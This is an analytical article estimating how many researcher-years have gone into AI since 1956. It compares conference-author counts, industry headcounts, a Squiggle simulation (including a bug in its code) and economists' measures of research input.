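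A much narrower estimate, from February 2026, covers research talent at firms that offer machine learning consulting. A search of 2,121 organisations found 403 such firms, and an analysis of their employees' LinkedIn profiles suggested that they employ about 1,100 highly technical researchers. These are researchers in a strict sense, but they are too small a part of the field to serve as the basis for a total. The estimate is useful mainly for showing how imprecise such counts can be. Even with data on individual career histories, its 80% confidence interval runs from about 250 to 3,200, a factor of more than 12.

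None of these figures updates Element AI's count of conference authors using the same definition. If that count kept growing after 2018 at its three-year average of 10.8% a year, it would reach about 46,000 authors in 2025. At the 19% growth of its final year, it would reach about 76,000. Both are plausible, since NeurIPS alone had more than 13,000 authors in 2023. Including the 180,000 researcher-years up to 2018, the total by 2025 would be about 410,000 at the lower growth rate and 490,000 at the higher one. At either rate, more than half of the researcher-years since 1956 came after 2018.

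## A simulation of the whole history from 1956 to 2025

niplav's contest entry of February 2025 does without Element AI's and Tencent's headcounts, or any other from after 1956. It is start-anchored, and gives a total of 150,000 to 5.4 million researcher-years, with a mean of 1.7 million.

The estimate is informal. QURI, a group that develops estimation software, ran the *$300 Fermi Model Competition* (2025) for Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from a few plausible guesses. The organisers valued novel approaches more than exhaustive research and told entrants that 20 minutes' work could win. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, did most of the scoring.

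niplav wrote the first version by hand in Squiggle, a programming language in which a variable can be a range of possible values instead of a single number. It gave 380,000 to 6.3 million researcher-years, with a mean of 1.5 million. niplav then asked Claude Sonnet for improvements and had Squiggle AI, a tool that writes Squiggle code, produce a second version with separate growth rates for the AI winters. The published total comes from this second version. In *Introducing Squiggle AI*, the tool's developer, Ozzie Gooen, wrote that there were not yet any quantitative measures of the quality of its output.

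### The inputs

| Input | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in 1956 | 40 to 60 | 50 |
| Yearly growth in ordinary periods | 8% to 15% | 11.4% |
| Yearly growth in the winters (1974–1980 and 1987–1993) | −5% to 10% | 2.2% |
| Yearly growth from 2012 | 15% to 40% | 26.9% |

None of the growth rates has a source. The AI judge flagged this but still scored the entry 7 out of 10 for robustness. The midpoint for ordinary periods happens to equal the 11.4% that Davidson took from paper counts, so it is at least a reasonable guess.

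The simulation starts with 50 researchers, which is the 10 to 12 people at the Dartmouth workshop multiplied by four or five to include people who weren't there. The code includes no explanation for the multiplier, but the result looks about right. In September 1956 John McCarthy, one of the workshop's organisers, listed 47 people interested in artificial intelligence. Some of them weren't doing research, so 50 may be a little high.

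A range in Squiggle is a lognormal distribution, meaning the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. According to the *Squiggle Functions Reference*, 90% of the probability lies between the two numbers. The median is the square root of their product. For ordinary growth, it is √(1.08 × 1.15) = 1.114, or 11.4% a year.

### One path through the model

The simulation draws a value from each range, calculates a headcount for every year from 1956 to 2025, and adds up the headcounts. It repeats this many times. The table shows a single history with every input set to the midpoint of its range.

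| Period | Headcount in first year | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| 1956–1973 | 50 | 2,600 |
| 1974–1980 (winter) | 350 | 2,600 |
| 1981–1986 | 450 | 3,600 |
| 1987–1993 (winter) | 860 | 6,400 |
| 1994–2011 | 1,830 | 96,400 |
| 2012–2025 | 7,700 | 770,500 |
| Total | | 882,000 |

By 2025 the headcount is about 170,000. Nearly 90% of the work falls between 2012 and 2025, and 2025 alone accounts for 19% of the total. The model counts all of 2025, although the contest closed in February. Stopping at the end of 2024 would give about 713,000 researcher-years.

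### Why the mean is nearly twice as high

The published mean of 1.7 million is nearly twice the 882,000 on this path because growth compounds. Thirteen years of growth multiply the headcount by about 6 at 15% a year, by 22 at the midpoint of 26.9%, and by 79 at 40%. The average of 6 and 79 is about 43, about twice the multiple at the midpoint. High growth rates therefore raise the mean by much more than low ones reduce it.

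The ordinary growth rate has the same effect over a longer period. Of the 69 years, 44 are ordinary, and over that time growth of 8% multiplies the headcount by 30, growth of 11.4% by 118 and growth of 15% by 469. The model draws one ordinary growth rate for each simulated history and applies it in all 44 years, so a history with high ordinary growth in the 1960s also has it in the 2000s. If the model drew a new rate every year, high and low years would largely cancel out and the range of totals would be much narrower. A single draw is the better choice because nobody knows the long-run average.

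For a lognormal quantity,

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of its logarithm. The total in this model is roughly lognormal with σ of about 1.1, which puts the mean at about 1.8 times the median. Working out the mean exactly from the input ranges gives 1.67 million, in line with the published figure.

Only about 28% of the simulated histories have totals above the mean. The median, close to 0.9 million researcher-years, is therefore the better figure to compare with a total calculated from single values, such as the 180,000 derived from Element AI's count.

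### An error in the code

In the table, the headcount nearly doubles between 1993 and 1994, from about 980 to 1,830. It then grows to 11,500 in 2011 and falls by a third in 2012, to 7,700. Both sudden changes come from a mistake in the formula for the years between the second AI winter and the boom, not from anything in the history of AI.

Let *a* be the yearly growth factor in ordinary periods (1.114 at the midpoint) and *w* the factor in winters (1.022). For any year *t* from 1994 to 2011, the code calculates

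50 × a¹⁸ × w⁶ × a^(t − 1980)

This gives 18 years of ordinary growth to 1974, six years of winter, and then ordinary growth from 1980 onwards, as if the second winter had never happened. The correct formula is

50 × a¹⁸ × w⁶ × a⁷ × w⁶ × a^(t − 1993)

The code's headcount is too high by a factor of (a/w)⁶, or 1.68, in each of the 18 years. From 2012 the code uses a separate formula that includes both winters, which is why the headcount suddenly drops.

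Correcting the mistake lowers the researcher-years for 1994–2011 from 96,400 to 57,400 and the total from 882,000 to 843,000. The published total is still usable, because the change is less than 5% in an estimate whose high end is 36 times its low end.

The error matters more for niplav's own question, which was how much work has gone into looking for a cleverer route than deep learning. The years before 2012 are more relevant to that question, because much of the work since then went into deep learning itself. The code gives about 112,000 researcher-years for the earlier period, and the corrected version gives 73,000. Both are small fractions of 1.7 million, so the search for alternatives was probably much smaller than the headline number suggests, although some people worked on neural networks before 2012 and some have worked on other approaches since.

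None of the code's three automatic tests compares 2011 with 2012. One checks that the headcount fell in the first winter by comparing 1975 with 1973. This test must fail because the simulated headcount is about 14% higher in 1975, since growth in 1974 is still at the ordinary rate and the midpoint growth rate for winters is slightly positive. The generated summary lists smooth transitions between periods among the model's assumptions, and the AI judge gave the entry 9 out of 10 for logical consistency in one of its runs.

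Another part of the code has almost no effect on the results. niplav had asked for less uncertainty in the early years and near the present, so Squiggle AI added random noise to the growth multiple, with a standard deviation that depends on the year. In 2025 the standard deviation is 0.138, while the multiple is about 3,400. Even in 1980, when the noise is largest relative to the multiple, it is about 1.5%. Practically all the spread therefore comes from the four ranges in the table of inputs.

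### What the winters do to the total

The 14 calendar years classed as winters in the model contain only about 9,000 researcher-years, or 1% of the total. Removing the winters still raises the total greatly, because growth after each winter resumes at the ordinary rate from a lower level, which makes every later year proportionally smaller. The next table uses the corrected formula and midpoint values.

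| Winters in the model | Headcount in 2012 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Both, with niplav's dates | 7,700 | 0.84 million |
| Second winter only | 12,900 | 1.41 million |
| Neither | 21,600 | 2.36 million |
| Both, with the second lasting until 2000 | 4,200 | 0.47 million |

Removing the AI winters from the simulation makes the 2012 headcount 2.8 times as high and adds about 1.5 million researcher-years to the total. Less than 1% of that increase comes from extra work during the winter years.

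The dates chosen for the winters affect the total about as much as the winters themselves do. In some accounts, the second winter lasts until about 2000 instead of 1993, and those seven extra years of slow growth cut the total almost in half.

It isn't clear that the number of researchers stagnated in either winter. The funding cuts of the 1970s fell mainly on a few large laboratories. The historian Thomas Haigh has argued that there was no winter in that decade, at least in the size of the field. He cites the membership of SIGART, the Association for Computing Machinery's AI group, which rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. That is about 23% a year, more than twice the model's upper limit for growth in a winter. Joining a society takes much less effort than doing research, so membership may have grown faster than the number of researchers. But it seems unlikely that membership would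 nearly triple in five years while the number of researchers hardly grew.

Sinick's paper counts don't show a winter either. They grew faster between 1965 and 1995, a period that includes both winters, than afterwards. The model instead has slow growth in much of the 1970s and 1980s and faster growth from 1993. If the paper counts are a fair guide to headcounts, the midpoint path has too few researchers in the middle decades. It has about 690 in 1985, when companies were spending over a billion dollars a year on AI, most of it on their own AI departments. Many people in those departments would have been building products, but 690 researchers worldwide still looks low.

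### Sensitivity to early growth

The table below shows the simulation's results when one input at a time is set to each end of its range and the others stay at their midpoints. The results come from the code as published.

| Input | Total at low end | Total at high end | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in 1956 (40 to 60) | 0.71 million | 1.06 million | 1.5 |
| Ordinary growth (8% to 15%) | 0.23 million | 3.48 million | 15 |
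| Winter growth (−5% to 10%) | 0.39 million | 2.03 million | 5 |
| Growth from 2012 (15% to 40%) | 0.42 million | 2.22 million | 5 |

Ordinary growth has the narrowest range of the three growth rates, at seven percentage points, but by far the largest effect. One extra percentage point of ordinary growth, sustained for 44 years, raises every headcount from 2012 onwards by 48%. One extra point of growth after 2012 raises the researcher-years since then by only 8%, because it has at most 13 years to compound and most of those researchers join late in that period.

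So the total depends most on how fast the field grew in decades that contributed very little work directly and have the poorest records. Better data on the boom would help less than one might expect, because most of the uncertainty about the 2025 headcount has already accumulated by 2012.

An end-anchored total depends very little on the early decades. If the 2025 headcount is fixed at 170,000 and the growth rates are applied backwards from there, removing both winters lowers the total from 843,000 to 837,000 researcher-years, a change of less than 1%. It also implies that only 18 people worked on AI in 1956, which is low but not absurd. By contrast, the same change nearly triples the start-anchored total.

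### The headcounts the model implies

In 2018 the midpoint path has about 32,000 researchers, about 40% more than the 22,400 conference authors that Element AI counted. That is surprisingly close for a model that uses no data after 1956 except the dates of booms and winters, though it may be partly luck. The model's growth of 26.9% a year from 2012 is faster than almost every measured rate for those years, including the 21% for conference attendance. This high growth may compensate for a headcount that was too low when the boom began.

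The simulated histories away from the midpoint fit much less well. The 90% range for the 2025 headcount runs from about 21,000 to 1.3 million. At the low end, the world would have had fewer AI researchers in 2025 than Element AI found at 21 conferences seven years earlier. The high end is about two and a half times Zeki's count. That count omits China, but even with China included, reaching 1.3 million would require a much broader definition of a researcher than the one that gives 40 to 60 people in 1956.

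A single recent headcount would remove most of this spread. If the 2025 figure is fixed at 170,000 and the growth rates before 2012 are set to their midpoints, any growth rate from 15% to 40% since 2012 gives a total between 0.6 and 1.4 million researcher-years. The top of that range is a little over twice the bottom, compared with 36 times in the published range, although the estimate becomes end-anchored.

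## Epoch AI's and economists' measures of research input

Epoch AI does not appear to have published a cumulative total of researcher-years. It lists 15 datasets, on subjects from chip sales to public opinion, and only the one on AI companies covers the workforce. Its researchers have counted authors in a few subfields, following economists who study whether new ideas are getting harder to find. These counts cover only parts of the field and are more useful for estimating growth rates than totals.

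### Staff at leading companies

Epoch AI's *AI companies* dataset covers revenue, funding, computing costs and staff at developers near the frontier, mostly from company statements and press reports. Its 51 staff records are meant to cover full-time, permanent employees in any job, so a lawyer at OpenAI counts as much as a researcher.

These companies have grown much faster than the field's long-run rate of 9% to 13% a year. According to *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, the number of employees grows by a factor of 2 a year at OpenAI, 2.4 at Anthropic and 1.4 at Google DeepMind. The Information reported that Anthropic grew even faster in one year, from 85 employees to 300.

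If Anthropic had always grown 2.4-fold a year, its cumulative total would equal about 14 months of work at its present size (1 / ln 2.4 = 1.14 years). For a field that has always grown at 10% a year, the total equals about ten years of work at its present size. Applying a company's growth rate to the whole field would therefore make a total calculated back from the field's present size far too low.

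Much of the companies' growth doesn't add to the number of AI researchers. A researcher who moves from a university to Anthropic was already in the field, and many new employees don't do research. Epoch AI found that sales and related roles rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's job openings in about a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Job openings reflect planned hiring rather than current staff, but a shift like this eventually changes the staff. If a company doubled in size while researchers fell from 50% to 40% of its employees, the number of researchers would have grown by 60%.

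Comparing companies is also difficult. For Google, Epoch AI counts the staff of Google DeepMind. This may leave out recruiters who work for DeepMind from elsewhere in Google, while the count for OpenAI includes its recruiters. Google also formed Google DeepMind by merging two of its laboratories, which made the division larger without adding anyone to the field.

### Authors in individual subfields

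For his 2020 master's thesis, *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?*, Tamay Besiroglu used Web of Science and arXiv to count the different people who had published on each area of machine learning, according to Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*. In computer vision, research effort rose about tenfold, but progress on standard tests didn't speed up. Clancy doesn't say how long the rise took. A tenfold rise is 26% a year if it took ten years and 58% if it took five.

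Besiroglu later used a similar count at Epoch AI. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) counts paper authors in OpenAlex for four areas of software research. It compares growth in their number with growth in efficiency, meaning how much less computing or training data a program needs to get the same result. The paper reports how fast efficiency doubled and the ratio of its growth rate to that of authors, so the growth rate of authors can be calculated from the two. For computer vision, efficiency doubled every nine months, which is a continuous rate of 92% a year (0.693 / 0.75). Dividing by the ratio of 1.45 gives 64% for authors, or 89% as a year-on-year rate.

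| Area | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Ratio of efficiency growth to author growth | Implied author growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 89% |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 58% |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 9% |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 8% |

SAT solvers are programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true, and linear programming is a standard method for problems such as scheduling. Both are old areas, and the number of authors in each grew about as fast as the slowest long-run series for AI as a whole. The number of authors in the two machine learning areas grew several times faster.

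The figure for computer vision implies that the number of authors rose nearly 600-fold in ten years. The count includes only papers that OpenAlex labels with both "computer vision" and "deep learning", so probably few papers from 2012 qualified, even though people had worked on computer vision for decades by then. Besiroglu's earlier count, which rose only tenfold, used other databases and, it seems, a broader definition. Erdil and colleagues warn that in a new field, narrow measures of input often grow far faster than broad ones because they start from a lower base.

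Epoch AI and the economists chose narrow measures to compare input with output. If the output is efficiency in computer vision, the relevant input is work on computer vision, and including people who build robots would make the comparison less accurate. Relative units are enough for this purpose, because a proxy's growth rate can be right even if its level is wrong.

A tally of the whole field needs the absolute number of researchers, and an index doesn't provide it. An index that rises from 1 to 10 could describe growth from 100 researchers to 1,000 or from 10,000 to 100,000. Adding up the author counts for every subfield wouldn't give a reliable total either, because someone who publishes on both computer vision and reinforcement learning would count twice.

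Research input can also be measured without counting people. For the chess program Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests completed each day on the computer network that tries out proposed changes. That number grew by 23% a year. It may be a better guide to the effort behind Stockfish than its number of programmers, but converting it into researcher-years would require knowing how many tests a programmer runs.

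### Research spending divided by a wage

Economists often have better records of research spending than of researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) converts spending into people by dividing it by the average income of American men with a university degree. The resulting number of "effective researchers" is how many people a research budget could hire if all of it went on wages.

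This measure has two advantages over a headcount. It gives less weight to less productive researchers, provided that employers pay them less, so it roughly adjusts for quality, which no researcher-year total for AI does. It also includes equipment and materials. Using this measure, Bloom and colleagues found that American research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year, while productivity growth had not risen.

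This measure also depends on what is included. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates that research effort on computer chips rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. The increase is eightfold if each firm's spending is counted only in proportion to the share of its patents that are in semiconductors, and 26-fold under a broader definition. For Intel alone, the increase was 347-fold, or 13.6% a year. Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971, so its growth is a poor guide to the industry's. Anthropic's growth is likewise a poor guide to the growth of the AI field today.

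The number of effective researchers grows faster than headcount when spending on equipment grows faster than spending on wages, which is very likely the case in AI. Suppose a laboratory employs 500 researchers at $400,000 each and spends another $200 million on computing. Its total budget of $400 million would pay for 1,000 researchers. A year later it employs 1,000 researchers at $500,000 each and spends $1 billion on computing. Its budget is now $1.5 billion, which would pay for 3,000 researchers at the new wage. Headcount has doubled, while the number of effective researchers has tripled.

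The choice of wage also affects the estimate. Bloom and colleagues used the income of graduates in general. If that income stayed at $100,000 in the example, the number of effective researchers would rise from 4,000 to 15,000, because the AI researchers' pay rise would be counted as additional effort. Some of the pay rise might reflect additional effort if the laboratory hired better people, but competition for the same people also raises pay.

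The computing bills are large enough for this to matter. Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* put OpenAI's cloud computing bill for 2025 at more than $15 billion, when the company had thousands of employees. At an assumed $500,000 per researcher, that would pay for 30,000 researchers. The bill also covers running ChatGPT, which isn't research, but even a third of it would pay for 10,000.

It is less clear whether effective researchers explain progress. Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the American data for 1948 to 2014 and couldn't rule out that the number of researchers had no influence on productivity (p = 0.13). Both series rise steadily, with a correlation of 0.974, so the 67 years of data are equivalent to only about three independent observations for separating the effect of more researchers from the effect of harder problems. A researcher-year total for AI would have a similar weakness,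 since it rises alongside nearly everything else in the field.

### The work done before the data begin

A study that relates progress to cumulative input has to include the work researchers did before its data begin. Omitting that work is a small problem for studies of AI as a whole, since so few people worked on AI before 1956, but it can be a serious one for a study of computer vision that starts in 2012.

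Suppose a study covering five years estimates how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative input. Researchers contribute 1,000 researcher-years in the first year and a total of 9,000 over the next four. Between the end of the first year and the end of the fifth, efficiency rises eightfold, or three doublings.

| Researcher-years before the study | Total after year 1 | Total after year 5 | Doublings of the total | Efficiency doublings per input doubling |
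|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| 2,000 | 3,000 | 12,000 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 20,000 | 0.9 | 3.5 |

The observations are the same in every row, but the estimated return to research varies by a factor of almost four. Both 2,000 and 10,000 are reasonable guesses for the number of researcher-years before the study. If the field had 1,000 researchers when the study began, the formula R ≈ L / g gives 2,000 for earlier growth of 50% a year and 10,000 for earlier growth of 10%. In some economic models, a return above 1 lets growth accelerate without limit, so the guess about earlier work can determine whether those models allow such acceleration.

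Researchers can estimate the earlier work instead of guessing it. The equation that Erdil and colleagues use includes only input during the study, and the starting level of efficiency reflects whatever came before. But fitting the equation requires efficiency measurements for at least four dates. For the four areas in the table of author growth, they had only an average rate of improvement, so they had to add assumptions about which values were plausible. The resulting 90% interval for linear programming runs from 0.2 to 3.1, even wider than the range in the example.

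This problem is smaller for estimates of physical equipment because old equipment wears out. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, estimated the stock of computing power in the United States by adding each year's purchases to the previous stock and subtracting depreciation. At a depreciation rate of 30% a year, for example, less than 3% of the original stock would remain after ten years, so a bad guess about it would soon stop mattering. A plain total of researcher-years includes no depreciation, so a bad guess stays in it permanently and becomes unimportant only if later work is much larger.

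Davidson's forecast needs the number of research attempts, including the ones that led nowhere, so it needs a total without depreciation. A total with depreciation would measure useful knowledge, which arguably does lose value over time. Much of what researchers learned about hand-written rules for recognising images, for example, is of little use to someone training a neural network.

### Labour in recent models

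Douglas and Verstyuk also have one of the few recent labour series that cover several decades. They use census and survey records to count Americans who work as computer scientists or computer systems analysts. They acknowledge that this group is much broader than AI researchers, but that doesn't matter for their purposes as long as AI researchers are a constant share of it.

That assumption is more defensible for the past than for the present. In Sinick's data, AI's share of computer science publications hardly changed between 1990 and 2010. It has since risen a great deal, even allowing for changes in labelling. Douglas and Verstyuk make the same assumption about AI's share of computing power, but doubt it. Revenue at Nvidia, which makes the chips most often used for AI, rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. They make no similar check for labour,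 so their series probably understates recent growth in the number of AI researchers.

In their model, research output depends on computing power raised to the power 0.2 and labour raised to the power 0.8. A 10% increase in researchers therefore raises output by about 8%, while a 10% increase in computing power raises it by about 2%. They took these weights from the share of wages in the American research and development industry. AI companies spend unusually large sums on computing, so 0.8 may be too high for these companies.

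The weights also allow for little growth in the number of researchers. Computing power that doubles every two years would alone double output every ten years, which is how fast Douglas and Verstyuk find that AI papers and patents grew. Any growth in labour raises the prediction above that rate. Papers and patents did mostly fall short of the model's predictions in the last decade of their data.

Forecasting models treat labour differently because they have to allow for machines doing some of it. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes two models that preceded it, Davidson's later model and Epoch AI's GATE. Both divide AI research into many tasks and estimate what share of them AI can perform. They calculate research input from that share and the computing power available for experiments and for running the automated workers. The AI Futures Project's model, which has 33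 parameters, combines labour and computing power into a rate of experiments, with a penalty for work that many people or machines do in parallel.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reduces this to eight. METR is a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI systems. In most of the paper's simulations, research output in 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level. The number of human researchers could not plausibly grow enough to produce such an increase, so nearly all of it has to come from automation and computing power.

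### Research done by AI systems

Most of the existing series leave out work done by AI. In an author count, someone who directs ten AI agents and writes one paper counts once, the same as someone who does all the work without AI. Epoch AI's staff data cover only people. Douglas and Verstyuk include computers as equipment but leave open how AI changes the productivity of the people who use it.

Effective researchers include AI labour, counted by what it costs. If a laboratory spends $500,000 on running AI agents and a researcher also costs $500,000, the agents count as one researcher, whether they do the work of one person or 50. If the same work later costs the laboratory half as much because the agents have become cheaper, measured research effort falls.

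Headcounts leave out work done by AI, which may already be significant at the leading companies. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. The figure is self-reported, and the work Claude leads may still involve human help. As a rough illustration, suppose that 1,000 people do the other 74% of the work and that Claude's share takes no human time. Doing all the work without Claude would then take 1,000 / 0.74, or about 1,350 people, so a headcount would leave out the equivalent of about 350 researcher-years each year.

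The true number could be higher or lower. People supervise the work that Claude leads, and some of it may be experiments that nobody would have bothered to run by hand. But Claude probably contributes to the work that people lead.

The effect is larger on growth rates than on totals. If AI had led almost none of the research a year earlier and the number of human researchers had grown by 10%, total labour in this example would have grown by 49%. Extending Element AI's count to 2025 gave 46,000 to 76,000 researchers and a total of 410,000 to 490,000 researcher-years. If AI did 26% of the work at every group for one year, which is unlikely because most groups differ from Anthropic, it would add only 4% to 5% to that total.

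METR's median forecast for 99% automation is late 2032. By the same arithmetic, one year of human work would then be equivalent to 100 years. Even with no more people than in 2025, the field would add more than ten times as many researcher-years in a single year as it had accumulated since 1956.

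## The estimates side by side and the inputs that separate them

Only niplav published a total for the whole field. The other totals below come from putting published headcounts and growth rates into the formula R = (L now − L at start) / g. Where a published headcount had no starting number, the table uses Davidson's assumption of ten researchers in 1956.

| Estimate | Whom it covers | 1956 | Latest headcount | Growth per year | Published total | Total by arithmetic |
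|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Element AI | Authors at 21 conferences | 10 | 22,400 in 2018 | 13.2% | None | 180,000 |
| Tencent, industry | People working in the AI industry | 10 | 200,000 in 2017 | 17.6% | None | 1.23 million |
| Tencent, with universities | The same, plus scholars and students | 10 | 300,000 in 2017 | 18.4% | None | 1.78 million |
| niplav | "AI researchers", undefined | 50 | 170,000 in 2025 (simulated) | Varies by period | 0.15 to 5.4 million, mean 1.7 million | 0.88 million at the midpoints |
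| Davidson's preferred rate | No direct count, papers as a proxy | 10 | 10,000 in 2020 (implied) | 11.4% | None | 93,000 |
| Zeki | Authors and inventors in 21 countries, without China | 10 | 523,000 in 2025 | 17.1% | None | 3.3 million |
| Rathinam and Kinoshita | AI developers in the United States | 10 | 519,000 in 2026 | 16.8% | None | 3.3 million |
| AI Impacts | Visits to 12 conferences | None | 32,150 in 2018 | 21% | None | Not possible |
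| Sinick | Everyone ever listed as an AI author | None | 260,000, undated | 12.7% (papers) | None | Not possible |
| Epoch AI | Authors in single subfields, staff of single companies | None | None for the field | 8% to 89% by subfield | None | Not possible |

The last three rows have no total because their figures don't give the number of people working on AI in a particular year.

### The totals at the end of 2019

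The headcounts come from years between 2017 and 2026. A field that grows by 13% a year doubles its total in under six years, so some of the differences above are due only to date. The next table shows the worldwide estimates recalculated to the end of 2019. It extends the 2017 and 2018 headcounts at their own implied growth rates, runs Zeki's count backwards and stops the simulation after 2019.

| Estimate | Headcount in 2019 | Researcher-years to the end of 2019 |
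|---|---|---|
| Davidson's preferred rate, from ten people | 9,000 | 83,000 |
| Element AI, steady growth | 25,400 | 204,000 |
| Element AI, growth by period | 24,800 | 267,000 |
| niplav, midpoint path as published | 41,000 | 275,000 |
| niplav, midpoint path with the code corrected | 41,000 | 236,000 |
| Zeki, run back from 2025 | 203,000 | 1.29 million |
| Tencent, industry | 277,000 | 1.70 million |
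| Tencent, with universities | 421,000 | 2.49 million |

Davidson dates the Element AI count a year late, and using that date would give a total of 183,000 instead of 204,000. The projections use each headcount as a year-end figure. Using it as the year's average would raise the Element AI total by about 6% and the Tencent totals by about 8%.

The simulation and the conference-author count give similar totals, although one runs forwards from 1956 and the other backwards from 2018. Their numbers of researchers over time agree less well. The simulation has about two-thirds more researchers in 2019 than the Element AI projection by period, but far fewer in the 1990s, and these differences largely cancel out in the totals.

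The same figure, 1.7 million, appears in both tables by coincidence. In the first it is the mean of niplav's simulation up to 2025, and in the second it is Tencent's industry count extended to 2019. Up to 2019, the simulation has a mean of roughly 0.4 million and a 90% range of roughly 60,000 to 1.3 million, if its total is close to lognormal. The Tencent total is above that range.

The number of people who have published in computer science gives a rough check on these estimates. *Analyzing the State of Computer Science Research with the DBLP Discovery Dataset* (2022) found 2,730,729 authors. If 10% of them worked on AI, which was MIRI's estimate of AI's share of the discipline, about 273,000 people have published on AI. Element AI's total of 204,000 researcher-years would then average nine months per person, and Tencent's industry total just over six years. Many students write one paper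 and leave, so six years looks high. Nine months is short even allowing for those students, so Element AI's total is probably too low to cover everyone who has published on AI. The 10% is the weak part of this check, since MIRI's study found shares up to four times as large when it included related fields.

### From Element AI's total to Tencent's

At the end of 2019, Tencent's industry total is 8.4 times the Element AI total. That ratio is the product of three factors.

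| Factor | Size |
|---|---|
| Headcounts as published (200,000 and 22,400) | 8.9 |
| Extending both headcounts to 2019 | 1.22 |
| Faster growth implied by the larger headcount | 0.77 |
| Ratio of the totals | 8.4 |

The first two factors make the 2019 headcounts differ 11-fold. The gap between the cumulative totals is almost a quarter smaller, because the estimate with the larger headcount also assumes faster growth, which implies a smaller field in the past. With Davidson's date for the Element AI count, the headcounts differ 12-fold and the totals 9-fold.

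Both growth rates come from joining a headcount to the same ten people in 1956, so a larger headcount automatically gives a faster rate, and the rates are not separate evidence. The entire gap comes from the two headcounts. Their dates differ by only one year, so the difference between them is mainly due to the choice of whom to count.

Estimates vary widely depending on who is counted. Element AI widened its survey from three conferences to 21 between its first and second reports, which is probably the main reason its count of publishing experts rose from 5,400 to 22,400. The second report also found 36,524 self-identified specialists online. A year later, according to BetaKit (2020), the company tracked 477,956 people in the AI industry, of whom 61% worked on turning AI into products, 38% in engineering and 1%, or about 4,800 people, in research. But in Tencent's data, Google and Microsoft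 alone had about 2,500 people in their research teams in 2017, and two companies are unlikely to have employed half of the world's AI researchers. Even people who agree to count only researchers will therefore get different answers, depending on how they classify job titles.

A white paper by Tencent Research Institute and BOSS Zhipin gives an even wider range. It counts fewer than 1,000 top people able to lead the field, and 300,000 people under its broader count. Growth from ten people in 1956 to 1,000 in 2017 would give about 13,000 researcher-years, while growth to 300,000 would give 1.78 million.

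Zwetsloot, Heston and Arnold (2019), in *Strengthening the U.S. AI Workforce*, cite three published figures for the global AI workforce: 22,000, 300,000 and, from the data company Diffbot, more than 700,000. They concluded that the right number depends on which kind of AI work the reader cares about. The same is true of cumulative totals. Readers need a narrow count to judge how hard people have looked for new methods, and a broad one to judge how much labour the industry has absorbed.

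Newer surveys at least label the groups they count. *Talent in talent out*, from interface, uses data from September 2025 and builds on a classification that separates AI-literate professionals, software and data specialists, and AI researchers and engineers. Nobody has comparable categories for earlier decades, so these surveys can't yet give a cumulative total of researcher-years.

### The inputs in order of effect

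The table compares the inputs by changing one at a time from a single base case. That case assumes 22,400 researchers in 2018, growth of 11.4% a year over the previous ten years, and before that a constant growth rate from ten people in 1956. It gives a total of 197,000 researcher-years. All the totals are again calculated from the inputs.

| Input | Values compared | Totals | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
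| Who counts as a researcher | 22,400 or 200,000 people | 197,000 or 1.62 million | 8.3 |
| End date | 2018 or 2025 | 197,000 or 431,000 | 2.2 |
| Growth from 2008 to 2018 | 8.8% or 21% | 224,000 or 130,000 | 1.7 |
| Growth before 2008 | 8% or 15% | 234,000 or 191,000 | 1.2 |
| Researchers in 1956 | 10 or 50 | 197,000 or 215,000 | 1.1 |

In the row for growth before 2008, the 1956 headcount is not fixed. The slower growth rate gives 139 people in that year, and the faster one gives five.

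The definition of a researcher affects the estimates far more than any other input. The order of the next two, the end date and recent growth, is less certain. The range for recent growth excludes the OECD's figure of 3% a year, which looks too low. Including it would raise the ratio for recent growth to 2.4 and rank that input above the end date.

The effect of the end date also depends on growth after 2018, which the case above keeps at 11.4%. In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), the number of authors in five AI subfields rose markedly from 2015 and peaked in 2023. If the number of researchers also stopped growing then, 431,000 is somewhat too high. A recent peak in publication data is weak evidence of that, because databases take time to add new papers.

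This order applies only to end-anchored totals. In niplav's start-anchored simulation, early growth has the largest effect, changing the total by a factor of 15, and the definition of a researcher affects the total only through the 1956 headcount. Two people can therefore disagree about which data are most worth collecting just because one works back from a recent headcount and the other works forward from an early one.

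### Growth of 11.4% and the missing researchers

Davidson's preferred growth rate doesn't fit the headcounts in his own appendix. Starting from his ten people,

10 × 1.114⁶⁴ ≈ **10,000 researchers in 2020**

which is fewer than Element AI or Tencent had found several years earlier. The same projection has about 8,100 people in 2018, when Element AI counted 22,400, and 7,200 in 2017, when Tencent counted 200,000. Davidson never combined the figures in this way, so his report contains no error of calculation. But the growth rate, the starting number and either headcount can't all be right for the same group of people.

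The easiest fix is to assume more researchers at the start. At 11.4% a year, 28 researchers in 1956 would grow to 22,400 by 2018, and 28 is believable given the 47 names on McCarthy's list. Reaching Tencent's 200,000 would take 276 people in 1956. That is too many if we count only researchers, but perhaps not if we also count the programmers and technicians who worked with them, as Tencent's definition would require.

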